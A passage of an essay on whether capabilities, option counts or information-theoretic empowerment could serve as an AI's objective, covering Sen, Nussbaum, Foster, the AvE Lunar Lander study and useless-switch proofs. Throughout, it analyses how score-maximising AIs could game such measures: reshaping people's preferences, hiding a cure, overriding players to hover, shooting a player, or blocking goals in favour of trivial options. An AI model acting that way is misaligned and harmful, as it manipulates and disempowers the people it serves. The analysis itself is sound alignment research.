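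Their model treats people's values as fixed, which matters for wireheading because an AI might first get the old woman to value bliss above everything else and then seal her in the pod. By her new values she would have lost nothing, so only the thresholds would count against sealing her in. But London and Heidari lower the thresholds for people with profound disabilities, to avoid setting an impossible standard, so an AI that applied the formula mechanically could lower someone's thresholds by disabling that person. London and Heidari say they don't currently intend anyone to automate their criteria. They offer the model as a common vocabulary for ethicists and AI developers.

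Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that the AI would need a deep understanding of what things mean and that the list of fundamental capabilities is difficult to compile. To apply item 7, for example, an AI has to recognise humiliation. Language models can now make many such judgements, as Claude did when it graded conversations for disempowerment. But those conversations had already happened, whereas an AI optimising for a high score may create situations that its own grader misjudges. The list remains difficult to compile because philosophers still disagree about it.

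Other recent work uses capabilities to guide the ethics of AI, not as a score for a machine to maximise. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) and *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) both draw on Nussbaum's version. The first stresses that people must be free to choose whether to use a capability, and the second warns that expanding capabilities doesn't always make people flourish. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes that AI should actively promote human flourishing, but declines to pick one theory of it because it holds that virtue, meaningful goals, satisfaction and happiness interact. They often support one another, but a person in the pod can be happy without the rest, and an AI would then need to know which matters more.

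### Who gets to write the list

Sen, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, refuses to endorse "one pre-determined canonical list of capabilities, chosen by theorists" without public discussion. He thinks the people whose lives are affected should decide what belongs on the list.

Nussbaum replies that anyone who promotes freedom without a list will promote some bad freedoms, such as the freedom to harass women at work. At a public discussion in 2001, Sen answered that freedom is always good in itself but people can use it badly, just as men can use their strength to beat women. Nussbaum finds this absurd for freedoms that are unjust by definition, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race. Other freedoms are trivial. A motorcyclist might pay a lot to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote, but she thinks only the vote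 is a basic entitlement. An AI guided by willingness to pay would then wrongly rank riding without a helmet above voting.

Nussbaum is right that an AI needs some way to tell important freedoms from trivial or harmful ones. But Sen's worry is more serious for AI than it was for philosophy, because a developer who built a list into a powerful AI would be imposing it on everyone the AI affected, while a philosopher can only argue for one. Some critics suspect that Nussbaum's list reflects the values of a modern American liberal, partly because it changed so little over years of discussion across cultures. She defends its appeal across cultures and says she offers it for democratic debate.

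The researcher Sabina Alkire combines the two approaches. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she starts with broad categories that philosophers have worked out, such as knowledge and play, and then asks local people to discuss what they need under each. In Pakistan she found that even very poor people valued religion and social participation as well as material goods. An AI could run such discussions on a much larger scale, but it could also easily steer them.

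### Whether the list is paternalistic

According to course notes from Pomona College, the capability approach is paternalistic in holding that some things are good for people whether or not they want them, but it doesn't restrict people's liberty for their own good, since they may leave their capabilities unused. The notes add that this freedom has a drawback, because people with adaptive preferences will base their choices on those preferences. Nussbaum (2014) partly answers this by arguing that the presence of capabilities in a society encourages people to hope for more, which prevents such preferences from forming.

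Nussbaum's main reply to the charge of paternalism is that people who disagree about how to live can all accept the list. A woman who believes that women should live in seclusion can support these opportunities for all women and use few of them herself. Nussbaum asks her only to agree that everyone should have certain basic opportunities and a way out of the life they lead, while a follower of Mill might also ask her to agree that an independent life is better. This is a good reply for a government that offers opportunities and lets people decide whether to use them, but it would be less convincing from an AI that judged its success by what people did with them.

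The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Rutger Claassen's point that a theory based on capabilities can be more or less paternalistic, depending on its details, and may have to promote some functionings. Nussbaum's rule about schooling is an example. The encyclopedia also cites Ian Carter, who holds that every capability should count, including those a theorist would leave off a list. A set of options may be better or worse partly because of the harmful things it allows, such as polluting a river, and a list of valuable capabilities leaves these out. If every capability counted, theorists would not have to choose which to include, but someone would still have to decide how much each one adds to a person's freedom, such as whether a tenth brand of washing powder adds as much as a vote.

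## Ranking freedom by counting options

If people can't agree on which freedoms matter, they could rank sets of options by the number of options in each. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) shows that this is the only way to rank sets by the freedom they give that satisfies three plausible assumptions. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the counting rule "naive". The theorem is useful mainly to people who object to the rule, because it means they have to reject at least one of the assumptions.

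An option set is a finite list of things from which a person can have exactly one. Write A ≻ B if set A gives more freedom than set B, A ~ B if they give the same amount, and A ⪰ B if A gives at least as much. The assumptions, or axioms, are:

1. All single options give equal freedom, since none of them leaves any choice: {x} ~ {y}.
2. Two options give more freedom than one of them alone: {x, y} ≻ {x}.
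3. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing it from both, doesn't change their order: A ⪰ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ⪰ B ∪ {x}, where x is in neither A nor B.

The ranking must also be consistent, so that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

Suppose the options are ways of getting to work. By axiom 1, {bus} ~ {walk}, and adding the train to both gives {bus, train} ~ {walk, train}. Similarly, {train} ~ {bicycle}, and adding walking to both gives {walk, train} ~ {walk, bicycle}. So {bus, train} ~ {walk, bicycle}, although these sets share no options. By axiom 2, {bus, train} ≻ {bus}, and adding walking to both gives {bus, train, walk} ≻ {bus, walk}. All pairs tie by the same reasoning, so these three options rank above every pair.

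The general proof works up from small sets. Suppose all sets of n options tie, and let A and B be two sets of n + 1 options each. If they share an option, removing it from both leaves two sets of n options, which tie, so A and B tie as well. If they share nothing, replacing one option in B with one from A gives a new set that shares an option with each of them. The new set ties with both, so A ties with B. Single options tie by axiom 1, so all pairs tie, then all triples, and so on. Now suppose A is larger than B. Any part of A that is the same size as B ties with B. Adding back the rest of A one option at a time increases freedom at each step, by axioms 2 and 3, so A beats B.

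Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the axioms to find out which one matters most. If two options need only give at least as much freedom as one, the only new possibility is that all sets tie. If adding the same option to two sets may also turn a lead into a tie, a ranking can count options up to a limit and ignore the rest. With a limit of three, a fourth way of getting to work adds no freedom. None of these rankings depends on what the options are, which Foster attributes to the axiom that all single options are equal.

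### Terrible options and duplicate buses

Sen gives an example, which Foster repeats, of one set with three good options (great, terrific and wonderful) and another with three terrible ones (bad, awful and dismal). Counting ranks the two sets equally, and would rank the terrible set higher if it had a fourth terrible option. Sen objects to the axiom that all single-option sets offer the same freedom. He imagines wanting to walk home from his office, and finds it absurd to say that a rule that lets him only hop home on one leg would leave him as much effective freedom as a rule that lets him only walk.

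A defender of counting could distinguish the amount of freedom from its value. Someone with three terrible options might have as much freedom as someone with three good ones, but it would be worth much less. This is a coherent view of what "freedom" means, but it doesn't help anyone choosing a target for an AI, because they need to know what is worth increasing.

Counting near-duplicates as separate options causes problems even when all the options are good. By axiom 1, {train} ~ {blue bus}. If we add to both sets a red bus that differs from the blue one only in colour, axiom 3 implies that {train, red bus} ~ {blue bus, red bus}. But the first set offers a real choice and the second hardly does. Axiom 3 fails here because it doesn't account for how the new option relates to those already in the set.

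A designer can't simply exclude trivial choices in advance, because new facts may make them important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two equally effective brands of washing liquid. If one turned out to affect people's health, the ability to choose between them would matter.

The count also depends on how finely you divide the options. Someone who can give a charity any amount up to £10 has 11 options in whole pounds and 1,001 in whole pennies. The count doesn't reflect why an option is missing, either. A black man might be unable to play professional football because of an injury, or because the state bans black players. He has one fewer career open to him either way, but the ban seems to reduce his freedom more.

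### What unchosen options are worth

Economists usually value a set of options by the option in it that the person most wants. This ranks three good options above three terrible ones and gives no extra value to a duplicate bus, but it also gives no extra value to any other option the person wouldn't choose.

In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) calls this an instrumental view of freedom, because it values options only for what they help people get. In a standard economic model, a consumer who lost every option except the best would be as well off as before. Sen agrees that freedom has instrumental value, sometimes even for people who don't use it. He credits India's free press and opposition parties with forcing governments after independence to act against threatened famines, and the people this saved presumably included many who couldn't read a newspaper.

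But Sen thinks freedom may also have intrinsic value, meaning it is worth having for its own sake. One reason is that choosing may itself be an important functioning. Another is that choosing something over real alternatives is different from having it as the only option. For example, Sen might choose to read *The Times* when he could read any newspaper, but if the government banned all the others, he might want a different one, or none at all.

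Suppose an AI could perfectly predict which film you would pick, and deleted all the others. You would lose nothing if freedom has only instrumental value, but you would lose something if it has intrinsic value. Even then, not every extra option would be valuable. Choosing a fresh apple over rotten ones takes no judgement, whether there is one rotten apple or ten.

### Repairing the count

In 1982 Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed that an option adds to freedom only if some reasonable person in the chooser's position would prefer it to everything else in the set. A train adds to the freedom of someone who always takes the bus, because a reasonable person might prefer the train. Hopping home adds nothing to walking home. They also proved that this rule is incompatible with treating all single options as equal:

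- {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}, because a reasonable person would rather walk.
- {hop} ~ {walk}, because all single options are equal.
- {walk} ~ {walk, hop}, because no reasonable person would rather hop.

Together, these imply that {walk, hop} gives more freedom than itself. The easiest way to avoid this contradiction is to drop the axiom about single options, which Sen's example had already given reason to doubt.

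Foster uses a similar idea to give each set of options a score. He starts with a list of all the options and a range of preferences that the person might have. A set scores one point for each option on the list that it can match or beat under all of those preferences. Suppose, in Sen's example of six options, that everyone prefers each good option to each terrible one, but people may rank the options within each group differently.

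| Options available | Simple count | Foster's count |
|---|---|---|
| Three terrible | 3 | 3 |
| One good | 1 | 4 |
| One good and three terrible | 4 | 4 |
| Three good | 3 | 6 |

This method ranks one good option above three terrible ones, and adding terrible options to a good one doesn't raise its rank. It ranks sets of options by their best option if the person could have only one set of preferences, and by the number of options if they could have any preferences at all.

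One rule, cruder than Foster's, counts the options in a set that at least one reasonable person would rank first. Three mediocre treatments with different side effects might score 3. If someone then discovered a cure that everyone preferred, the score would fall to 1, and an AI that maximised the score would hide the cure. Foster's rule avoids this because adding an option never lowers the count.

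Either way, someone has to decide which preferences are reasonable. Options that only eccentric people want don't count if the range is narrow, but duplicates count again if it is too wide. The red bus then counts as much as the train if even one reasonable person slightly prefers red buses.

Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe deal with duplicates by measuring diversity. They give a weight to each attribute an option might have, then add up the weights of the attributes found in the set, counting each attribute once. Suppose that travelling by road and travelling by rail each have a weight of 4, and each colour of bus has a weight of 0.1. A set containing only a blue bus scores 4.1. Adding a red bus raises the score to 4.2, while adding a train instead raises it to 8.1.

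This requires judging which differences matter, and an option can be very different without being good. A bus that drives into a lake differs more from the blue bus than the red bus does. To stop it from adding more to the score, you would have to ignore that difference because nobody wants to end up in a lake, which brings preferences back in.

In 1979 the economist David Kreps argued that people who care only about what they end up with might still want to keep their options open, because they may not yet know what they will want. Kenneth Arrow later applied the idea to freedom. Foster illustrates it with Kamala, a fan of Bollywood films who loves dance scenes and dislikes fights on some nights, and feels the reverse on others. Both moods are equally likely, and she must choose a selection of films before she knows which mood she will be in.

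| Film | Value in a dance mood | Value in a fight mood |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly dancing | 5 | −5 |
| Mostly fighting | −3 | 3 |
| Equal amounts of both | 0 | 0 |

To value a selection, take the best film for each mood and average the two values:

dance film only: ½ × 5 + ½ × (−5) = 0

dance film and fight film: ½ × 5 + ½ × 3 = 4

The fight film alone is also worth 0 on average, but the two films together are worth 4. Adding the film with equal amounts of dancing and fighting would gain nothing, because Kamala would never pick it. A second copy of the dance film would also gain nothing.

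This is the most convincing of the repairs, because it deals with both terrible options and duplicates and gives a reason for wanting more than one good option. But it relies on a forecast of what Kamala will want, and an AI might be able to change what she wants. If the AI got her into a dance mood every night, the dance film alone would be worth 5, more than the 4 she had before. The AI could therefore take away the fight film, narrow her tastes and still raise its score. A designer could prevent this by freezing the forecast before the AI interacted with her, but the forecast would then go out of date as her tastes changed for ordinary reasons.

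Since these repairs depend so much on preferences, targeting opportunities instead of preferences may help less than it first appears. Roberto Fumagalli argued in 2022 that opportunities don't give welfare economics a more reliable or informative foundation than preferences do. But the difference matters with a powerful AI, which has less to gain from changing one person's wants if its score is based on a wide, fixed range of reasonable preferences than if it is based on whatever that person currently wants.

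### An AI paid by the option

An AI that earned a point for every option it gave people would look for the cheapest options to add. If a railway line cost 100 units, repainting a bus cost 1, and each counted as one new option, the AI could add one option by building the railway or 100 by repainting buses for the same money. It could also gain a point by replacing a hospital that offered three good treatments with one that offered four useless ones.

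Simple counting gives the plainest kind of wireheading the lowest possible score, because the woman in the sealed pod has only one option. But the AI could raise her score above that of most people outside by giving her a panel with a thousand buttons, each producing a slightly different kind of bliss. Foster's count would be harder to inflate this way, provided that the range of preferences included those of people who would rather go home than press any of the buttons.

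The intrinsic value of choice is a poor argument for rewarding an AI according to how many options it gives people. Sen values the activity of choosing, and a woman with a thousand buttons to choose from doesn't do a thousand times as much choosing. She may even find the choice exhausting.

Counting also assumes that people always get what they choose, a criticism that Foster credits to the economist Walter Bossert. A bus that turns up half the time has to count as either a full option or no option. A measure in bits allows for unreliability, but it would still give a high score to a board of useless switches that all worked perfectly.

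## Empowerment as channel capacity, and a Lunar Lander assistant that hovered

The best-known way to measure opportunities in bits is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They wanted one measure that any animal or robot could use to judge its situation when it had no particular task, and were not trying to measure wellbeing. Their advice was "everything else being equal, keep your options open". They noted that players of the board game Othello do well to keep many moves available, that a high-status chimpanzee has more choice of mates, and that a person with money can do more things.

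Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use a corkscrew to explain the appeal of empowerment. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no wine to open and have never worked out how it would affect their lives. People also prefer to be rich, healthy and free, perhaps partly because this prepares them for many things they might later want to do.

### The most information a person's actions could carry

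Suppose someone takes n actions in a row, chosen in advance, and then looks at the result. Their empowerment is

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

- A is the sequence of n actions.
- S is what the person perceives after the last action.
- p(a) is the probability that the person chooses a particular sequence a.
- I(A; S) is the mutual information between the actions and the result, in bits.
- "Max over p(a)" means trying every possible way of choosing actions and keeping the highest value.

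The formula for mutual information is

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) × p(s|a) × log₂(p(s|a) / p(s))

Here p(s|a) is the probability of perceiving s after doing a, p(s) is the overall probability of perceiving s, and Σ means adding up the terms for every combination of a and s. If someone presses the panel's four buttons equally often, and each button turns the lamp a different colour, then p(a) and p(s) are both ¼, and p(s|a) is 1 for the colour that button produces. Each button contributes ¼ × 1 × log₂(4) = 0.5 bits, so the total is 2 bits.

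Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, because the same formula gives the most information a telephone line can carry. With empowerment, the world takes the place of the line, and the person sends a message through it by acting and receives it by perceiving.

Taking the maximum matters when some options are unreliable. Suppose a panel has three buttons: one always turns the lamp red, one always turns it green, and one picks red or green at random. Someone who presses all three equally often transmits about 0.67 bits. Someone who presses only the first two, equally often, transmits 1 bit. Empowerment is the maximum, so it is 1 bit for everyone who has the panel, even a person who only ever presses the red button.

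Influence counts toward empowerment only if the person can perceive it. In *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive any effect of the neuron firing, directly or indirectly, the ability adds nothing to your empowerment.

When nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes a person can tell apart. It therefore ranks situations as Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule would if applied to outcomes. Two actions with the same result count once, so exact duplicates add nothing. But a red bus and a blue bus still count as two options for anyone who can tell the colours apart, and three terrible outcomes still count as much as three good ones.

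### Two moves on a grid

Klyubin and colleagues' first example is an endless grid of squares. At each step an agent can move one square left, right, forward or back, or stay where it is, and it always perceives its position. Two steps allow 5 × 5 = 25 sequences of moves, but many of them end in the same place. Left then forward, for instance, leads to the same square as forward then left. The 25 sequences lead to 13 squares:

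- the starting square, which 5 sequences reach;
- the four squares next to it, which 2 sequences each reach;
- the four diagonal squares, which 2 sequences each reach;
- the four squares two steps away in a straight line, which 1 sequence each reaches.

The agent's empowerment is log₂(13), or about 3.70 bits. If it chose all 25 sequences equally often, its moves would carry only about 3.54 bits, because it would end up on its starting square too often. To reach 3.70 bits, it would have to choose its moves so that all 13 squares were equally likely.

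Walls lower the number of squares an agent can reach, because an agent that tries to walk into a wall stays where it is. From a corner, it can reach only 6 squares.

| Position | Squares within two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| In the open | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Beside a wall | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Walled in on all four sides | 1 | 0 bits |

On an open grid, an agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 squares in n steps, so five steps give 61 squares, or 5.93 bits of empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues then added a box. If the box couldn't be moved, it got in the way, and the agent's empowerment nearby fell to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent could push the box, its empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 combinations of final positions for the agent and the box. This gain disappeared if the agent couldn't perceive the box.

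### Why the sealed pod scores zero

The woman in the sealed pod resembles the last row of the table. Whatever she does, she stays where she is and feels the same bliss. Klyubin and colleagues say that an agent with a hundred possible actions has no control at all if it always perceives the same result. Her empowerment is therefore zero, and her bliss doesn't raise it because pleasure isn't in the formula. An AI that maximised empowerment would have a strong reason to let her out and no reason to seal her in.

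Strictly, the score is zero only if she can't perceive her own movements. If she can wiggle her fingers and feel them move, she still has some empowerment, though far less than she would have outside.

The dead also have zero empowerment. Salge and colleagues treat a complete loss of empowerment as equivalent to death, which gives an AI a reason to keep people alive in ordinary circumstances. But by the same equivalence, an AI scored on the woman's empowerment would have no reason to keep her alive in the pod unless it expected that someone might let her out.

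A pod with a convincing virtual world would be harder to rule out. If the woman could walk about, build things and push boxes there, she would perceive a different result from each action, and her score might be higher than that of most people outside. A designer could prevent this by measuring people's effects on the physical world instead of on their own perceptions. Her score would then be low, but fitting someone with an electrode still wouldn't lower their score if they remained able to go wherever they liked.

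Empowerment may still be connected to how people feel. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) cites an experiment in which people had to control a system. Participants associated low empowerment with frustration, and performed better when their empowerment was high. This is a reason to think people dislike having no control, but we can infer little from it about someone whose electrode prevents frustration.

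### A replacement for Asimov's laws

Klyubin and colleagues were interested in agents that maximise their own empowerment, which could be dangerous in a powerful AI. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed that robots also maximise the empowerment of the people they work with.

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws say that a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey people unless this would cause harm, and must protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two laws. A robot can follow these laws only if it understands words such as "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute. Salge and Polani wanted something that a robot could calculate from a model of how actions affect the world. They suggested a quantity to do roughly the job of each law:

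| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose perceptions | Asimov's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The person's | The person's | Prevent harm |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's | The robot's | Obey |
| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | Protect itself |

In one of their simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's way but can't damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. A robot that maximised human empowerment would move there without being told that lasers are dangerous. It would do so only when the person was close enough to cross, and it would avoid standing right next to them, where it would be in the way.

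The second quantity gives the robot a reason to stay where the person can influence it and to respond to them consistently. This is much weaker than obedience, since it doesn't matter what the response is. A robot that always went left when someone pointed right would score as well as one that always went right. Salge and Polani hope that people could learn how such a robot responds and use this to direct it.

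Salge described an early trial in a 2017 Quanta Magazine interview, *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*. He and his colleagues gave a computer-controlled companion in a video game the goal of maximising its own empowerment and the player's. It killed enemies who threatened the player and occasionally jumped in front of a bullet. But it kept away from the player, because it was programmed to assume that players act at random and might shoot it at any time. The researchers fixed this by adding the assumption that the player wouldn't destroy the companion's empowerment.

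The companion also sometimes shot the player. A player with ten health points could lose eight or nine and still do everything as before. The companion looked only two or three steps ahead, too short a time for the lost health to affect the player's options, so its objective did not discourage shooting. The researchers changed the game so that injuries reduced what the player could do. Salge said that looking further ahead could also have solved the problem.

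Looking further ahead takes much more computation, however. With five possible actions at each step, there are 25 sequences of two steps but almost 10 million sequences of ten. Researchers have found faster approximations, but a robot that considers only the next few seconds may still oppose things that help people over years. Salge and Polani give the example of environmental laws, which restrict what people can do now to prevent greater damage later.

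Someone also has to choose which of a person's perceptions the robot should model. If it models only the person's position, it will protect their freedom of movement and ignore their ability to read, talk or see a view. This is similar to choosing the capabilities on Nussbaum's list, but harder to debate in public because the choice is hidden in a technical specification.

Salge and Polani don't claim to offer a complete ethics for robots. They see the three quantities as secondary to the robot's job, and they leave open how to weigh them against each other. If human empowerment always came first, the robot would in practice ignore the other two, because there is nearly always some way to increase human empowerment slightly. They suspect that human empowerment over a long enough period would be enough by itself, since people can do more with robots that work and respond to them. That is plausible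 for useful robots, but nobody had tested it over long periods.

They also point out that an agent maximising its own empowerment might stand near a cliff, because being able to jump is another option, even though it wouldn't jump. If there were some risk of slipping, it would move back a little. A robot maximising a person's empowerment would have the same reason to value the person's access to the cliff, which is Sen's problem of terrible options again.

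### Helping without guessing the goal

In *AvE* (2020), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to use the idea successfully in an assistant for real people. An assistant usually infers what someone is trying to do and helps them do it, which works badly if it guesses wrong. AvE, short for "Assistance via Empowerment", instead makes it easier for people to do whatever they want. If heavy objects were blocking someone's way down a hallway, such an assistant would clear a path instead of carrying the person to where it thinks they are going.

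The assistant learns by trial and error to maximise a reward:

R = R_original + c × E_human

R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions. E_human is an estimate of the person's empowerment in their current situation, and c is a weight the designer chooses.

Du and colleagues first tested this on a simulated person trying to reach a particular square on a grid. Blocks too heavy for the person to move stood in the way, and the assistant could move them but didn't know which square was the goal. It estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different final positions of the person and the blocks. In one version, four blocks surrounded the person in the centre of the grid. In another, two blocks trapped the person in a corner. Each version had 100 trials, and a trial failed if the person hadn't reached the goal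 after 1,000 steps.

| Assistant | Success in centre | Average steps in centre | Success in corner | Average steps in corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 | 92% | 4.51 |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.80 | 100% | 5.24 |

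Goal inference was best when the assistant had a short list that included the right goal. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes put a block on the square the person wanted to reach. The person then waited beside the block, and the assistant learned nothing more about their goal because they had stopped moving. Maximising empowerment avoided this problem but took more steps. The averages leave out failed trials, so they may exaggerate how much faster goal inference was if the trials it failed were the harder ones.

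The gap in success was large only in the centre. A better goal-inference assistant might also have realised that someone waiting beside a block wants it moved. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, since an assistant that switched to maximising empowerment when the person got stuck would have moved the block.

### The Lunar Lander study

Real people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which you fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The game is hard because the spacecraft moves fast and tips over easily. An AI copilot could override the player's commands. During training it got a reward for landing in the right place, but it couldn't see where that was and had to rely on the player's last 20 commands.

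Calculating empowerment would have been too slow for a copilot that had to learn while people played, so Du and colleagues used a rough substitute. At each moment, a program simulated ten random sequences of actions and measured how widely the lander's final positions varied. More variation meant a higher estimate of empowerment.

Variance differs from channel capacity in two important ways. If a strong wind blew the lander around regardless of what the player did, its final positions would vary a lot even though the player had no control. The substitute therefore assumes that random disturbances are small and about equally strong everywhere. Variance also increases with the distance between outcomes. Two equally likely landing places 10 metres apart have a variance of 25. Eleven equally likely places spaced evenly over the same 10 metres have a variance of only 10, although they offer about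 3.46 bits of choice rather than 1. In the grid experiment, the substitute did almost as well as a direct estimate of empowerment, with success rates of 99% to 100%, but the person needed about 7 to 9 steps.

Before recruiting people, Du and colleagues tested the copilot with four simulated bad pilots. One pressed the wrong button 30% of the time. The copilot raised this pilot's landing rate from 11.6% to 30.7%, while an otherwise similar copilot without the empowerment bonus lowered it to 8.5%. The two copilots did about equally well with a pilot that often repeated its previous command.

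Twenty people aged 21 to 49 then took part in the main study. They practised for 25 games and played 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the copilots differed. The researchers varied which copilot came first because players might improve as they played. Players landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that had the empowerment bonus. A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.0001), although two in three attempts still failed even with the bonus.

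Players agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot had made parts of the task easier, with an average of 6.4 out of 7 compared with 5.55. They also tended to feel more in control, at 4.7 compared with 3.6, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. Some players commented that the copilot helped by slowing and steadying the lander, but gave them less control over the left and right thrusters. Although it took away some control over the buttons, it gave them more control over where they ended up, which is presumably what they cared about.

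The study shows that a small bonus for something like empowerment can improve an assistant that also has a task. It doesn't show whether empowerment works as the only goal, or how pursuing it affects anyone besides the user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) notes that earlier research of this kind, including AvE, mostly involved one assistant and one user.

### Why the assistant wouldn't land

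The weight c in the human study was 0.001, which had worked best when Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 with the simulated pilots. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. They attribute this to too much emphasis on stability, but the formula suggests a more basic reason, which is that landing removes the options the copilot is meant to preserve. A lander in the air can still go to many different places, but it can't once it has landed.

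Some invented numbers show how c, the weight on empowerment, changes the copilot's best choice. Suppose landing earns 100 points and running out of time loses 100. A lander has 5 units of empowerment at every step in the air and none on the ground, and a game lasts up to 1,000 steps. Landing at once scores 100 points, and hovering until time runs out scores 5,000c − 100. With c at 0.001, hovering scores −95, so the copilot should land. With c at 1, hovering scores 4,900. Hovering is the better choice when c exceeds 0.04.

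People give up options whenever they commit to something. Someone who spends their savings on a house can no longer spend them on travel or a business. An AI that maximised their options might therefore try to stop them from buying the house, even though part of the point of having savings is being able to spend them.

One reply is that the game exaggerates the problem by ending when the lander touches down. A real pilot can get out, refuel and take off again, so an assistant that looked far enough ahead would have more reason to land. Similarly, training as a doctor closes off other careers for some years but opens up many possibilities later. This reply works for commitments that eventually lead to more options, but not for someone who wants to give away a fortune or spend their last months quietly at home.

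Another solution is to give empowerment a small weight, which was enough in Lunar Lander because the copilot also had a reward for landing. But empowerment was attractive because an assistant wouldn't need to know what people want. If nobody has specified a goal, there is no other reward to outweigh the incentive to hover.

### A board of useless switches

A hovering assistant at least preserves options that the player might want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that maximising channel capacity can also lead an assistant to replace everything a person wants with useless options.

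In their example, a person is in a hub with four rooms around it and wants to enter one of them. There is also a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. At each of three steps, the person can try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait. The robot doesn't know which room the person wants. It can either make the switches work and block the rooms, or open the rooms and freeze the switches.

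If the switches work, the person can flip one of the seven or leave them all alone at each step, which gives eight distinguishable choices. Over three steps, this makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. If the rooms are open, the person can enter any of the four at the first, second or third step, and then stays there. This makes 12 histories, and never entering a room makes a 13th, for 3.70 bits.

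| What the robot does | Possible histories | Channel capacity | Rooms the person can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the switches work and blocks the rooms | 512 | 9 bits | 0 of 4 |
| Opens the rooms and freezes the switches | 13 | 3.70 bits | 4 of 4 |

A robot that maximised channel capacity would choose the switches, although the person could then achieve none of their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories, while Klyubin and colleagues' original definition counts only what the person perceives at the end, but the robot would make the same choice under either definition. The switches can end up in 64 arrangements after three steps (6 bits), while with the rooms open the person can end up in five places (about 2.32 bits).

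More time makes the problem worse, because the person can keep flipping switches but can enter a room only once. With ten steps, the switches offer 30 bits and the rooms about 5.36. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a capacity-maximising robot will prefer the switches if they outnumber the rooms, however many steps there are.

In this example, the robot keeps the rooms blocked whatever the person does with the switches, so it would not help the person to signal which room they want, even though two bits would be enough to pick out one of four rooms.

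The robot's all-or-nothing choice is artificial, and a sensible designer would leave the switches out of the calculation. But the real world has far more details that a person could influence than goals that a person is likely to have. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say, we care whether a room is clean, not about the position of each dust particle. An AI might add more bits of empowerment by letting people arrange the dust than by helping them clean the room. Klyubin and colleagues noted in 2005 that an agent that could make and see a flash in the dark would gain empowerment whether or not the flash was useful. They wanted a measure that didn't depend on what actions mean, which is why the switches count towards empowerment.

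Heitzig and Potham similarly object that channel capacity leaves out whether people can attain goals. They add that it ignores people's limited ability to use their options and gives no way to combine the empowerment of several people. Their measure counts attainable goals. Effective empowerment, the measure in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), depends on how people actually behave, so it would also favour opening the rooms if the person only ever tried the doors.

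## Assistants trained on the influence people actually exercise

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Vivek Myers and colleagues trained assistants to increase the influence that people have when they behave as they normally do. Their measure, effective empowerment, drops the maximum from channel capacity and counts the influence someone has under their own policy:

E = average of Σ γᵗ × I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

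- aₜ is what the person does at step t, and sₜ is the state at that step.
- s⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later step, with nearer steps more likely.
- I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ) is the number of bits that the person's action tells you about the later state if you already know the current one.
- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far ahead to look. If it is 0.9, the later state is about ten steps away on average.
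- The sum covers all the steps, with each one counting γ times as much as the one before.
- The average is over the ways events could unfold, given how the person and the assistant behave.

The robot must choose between opening four rooms and switching on a board of useless switches. Suppose the person is equally likely to want each room and heads straight for the one they want. If the rooms are open, the person's first move carries 2 bits of information about where they end up. If the robot blocks the rooms, trying a door does nothing, so the move carries 0 bits. A robot that maximised effective empowerment would therefore open the rooms, while one that maximised channel capacity would switch on the switches.

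The two measures usually differ less than this. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared them in 50,000 randomly generated situations with eight possible actions and five possible outcomes, any of which the simulated person might want. Channel capacity averaged 0.585 bits, and exercised influence averaged 0.497 bits. When the situations were split into groups of 50, the same situation scored highest on both measures in 57.8% of groups, and the one with the most exercised influence was nearly always close to the top on capacity. The situations contained no useless switches, so there was little to make the measures differ.

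### What changes when behaviour counts

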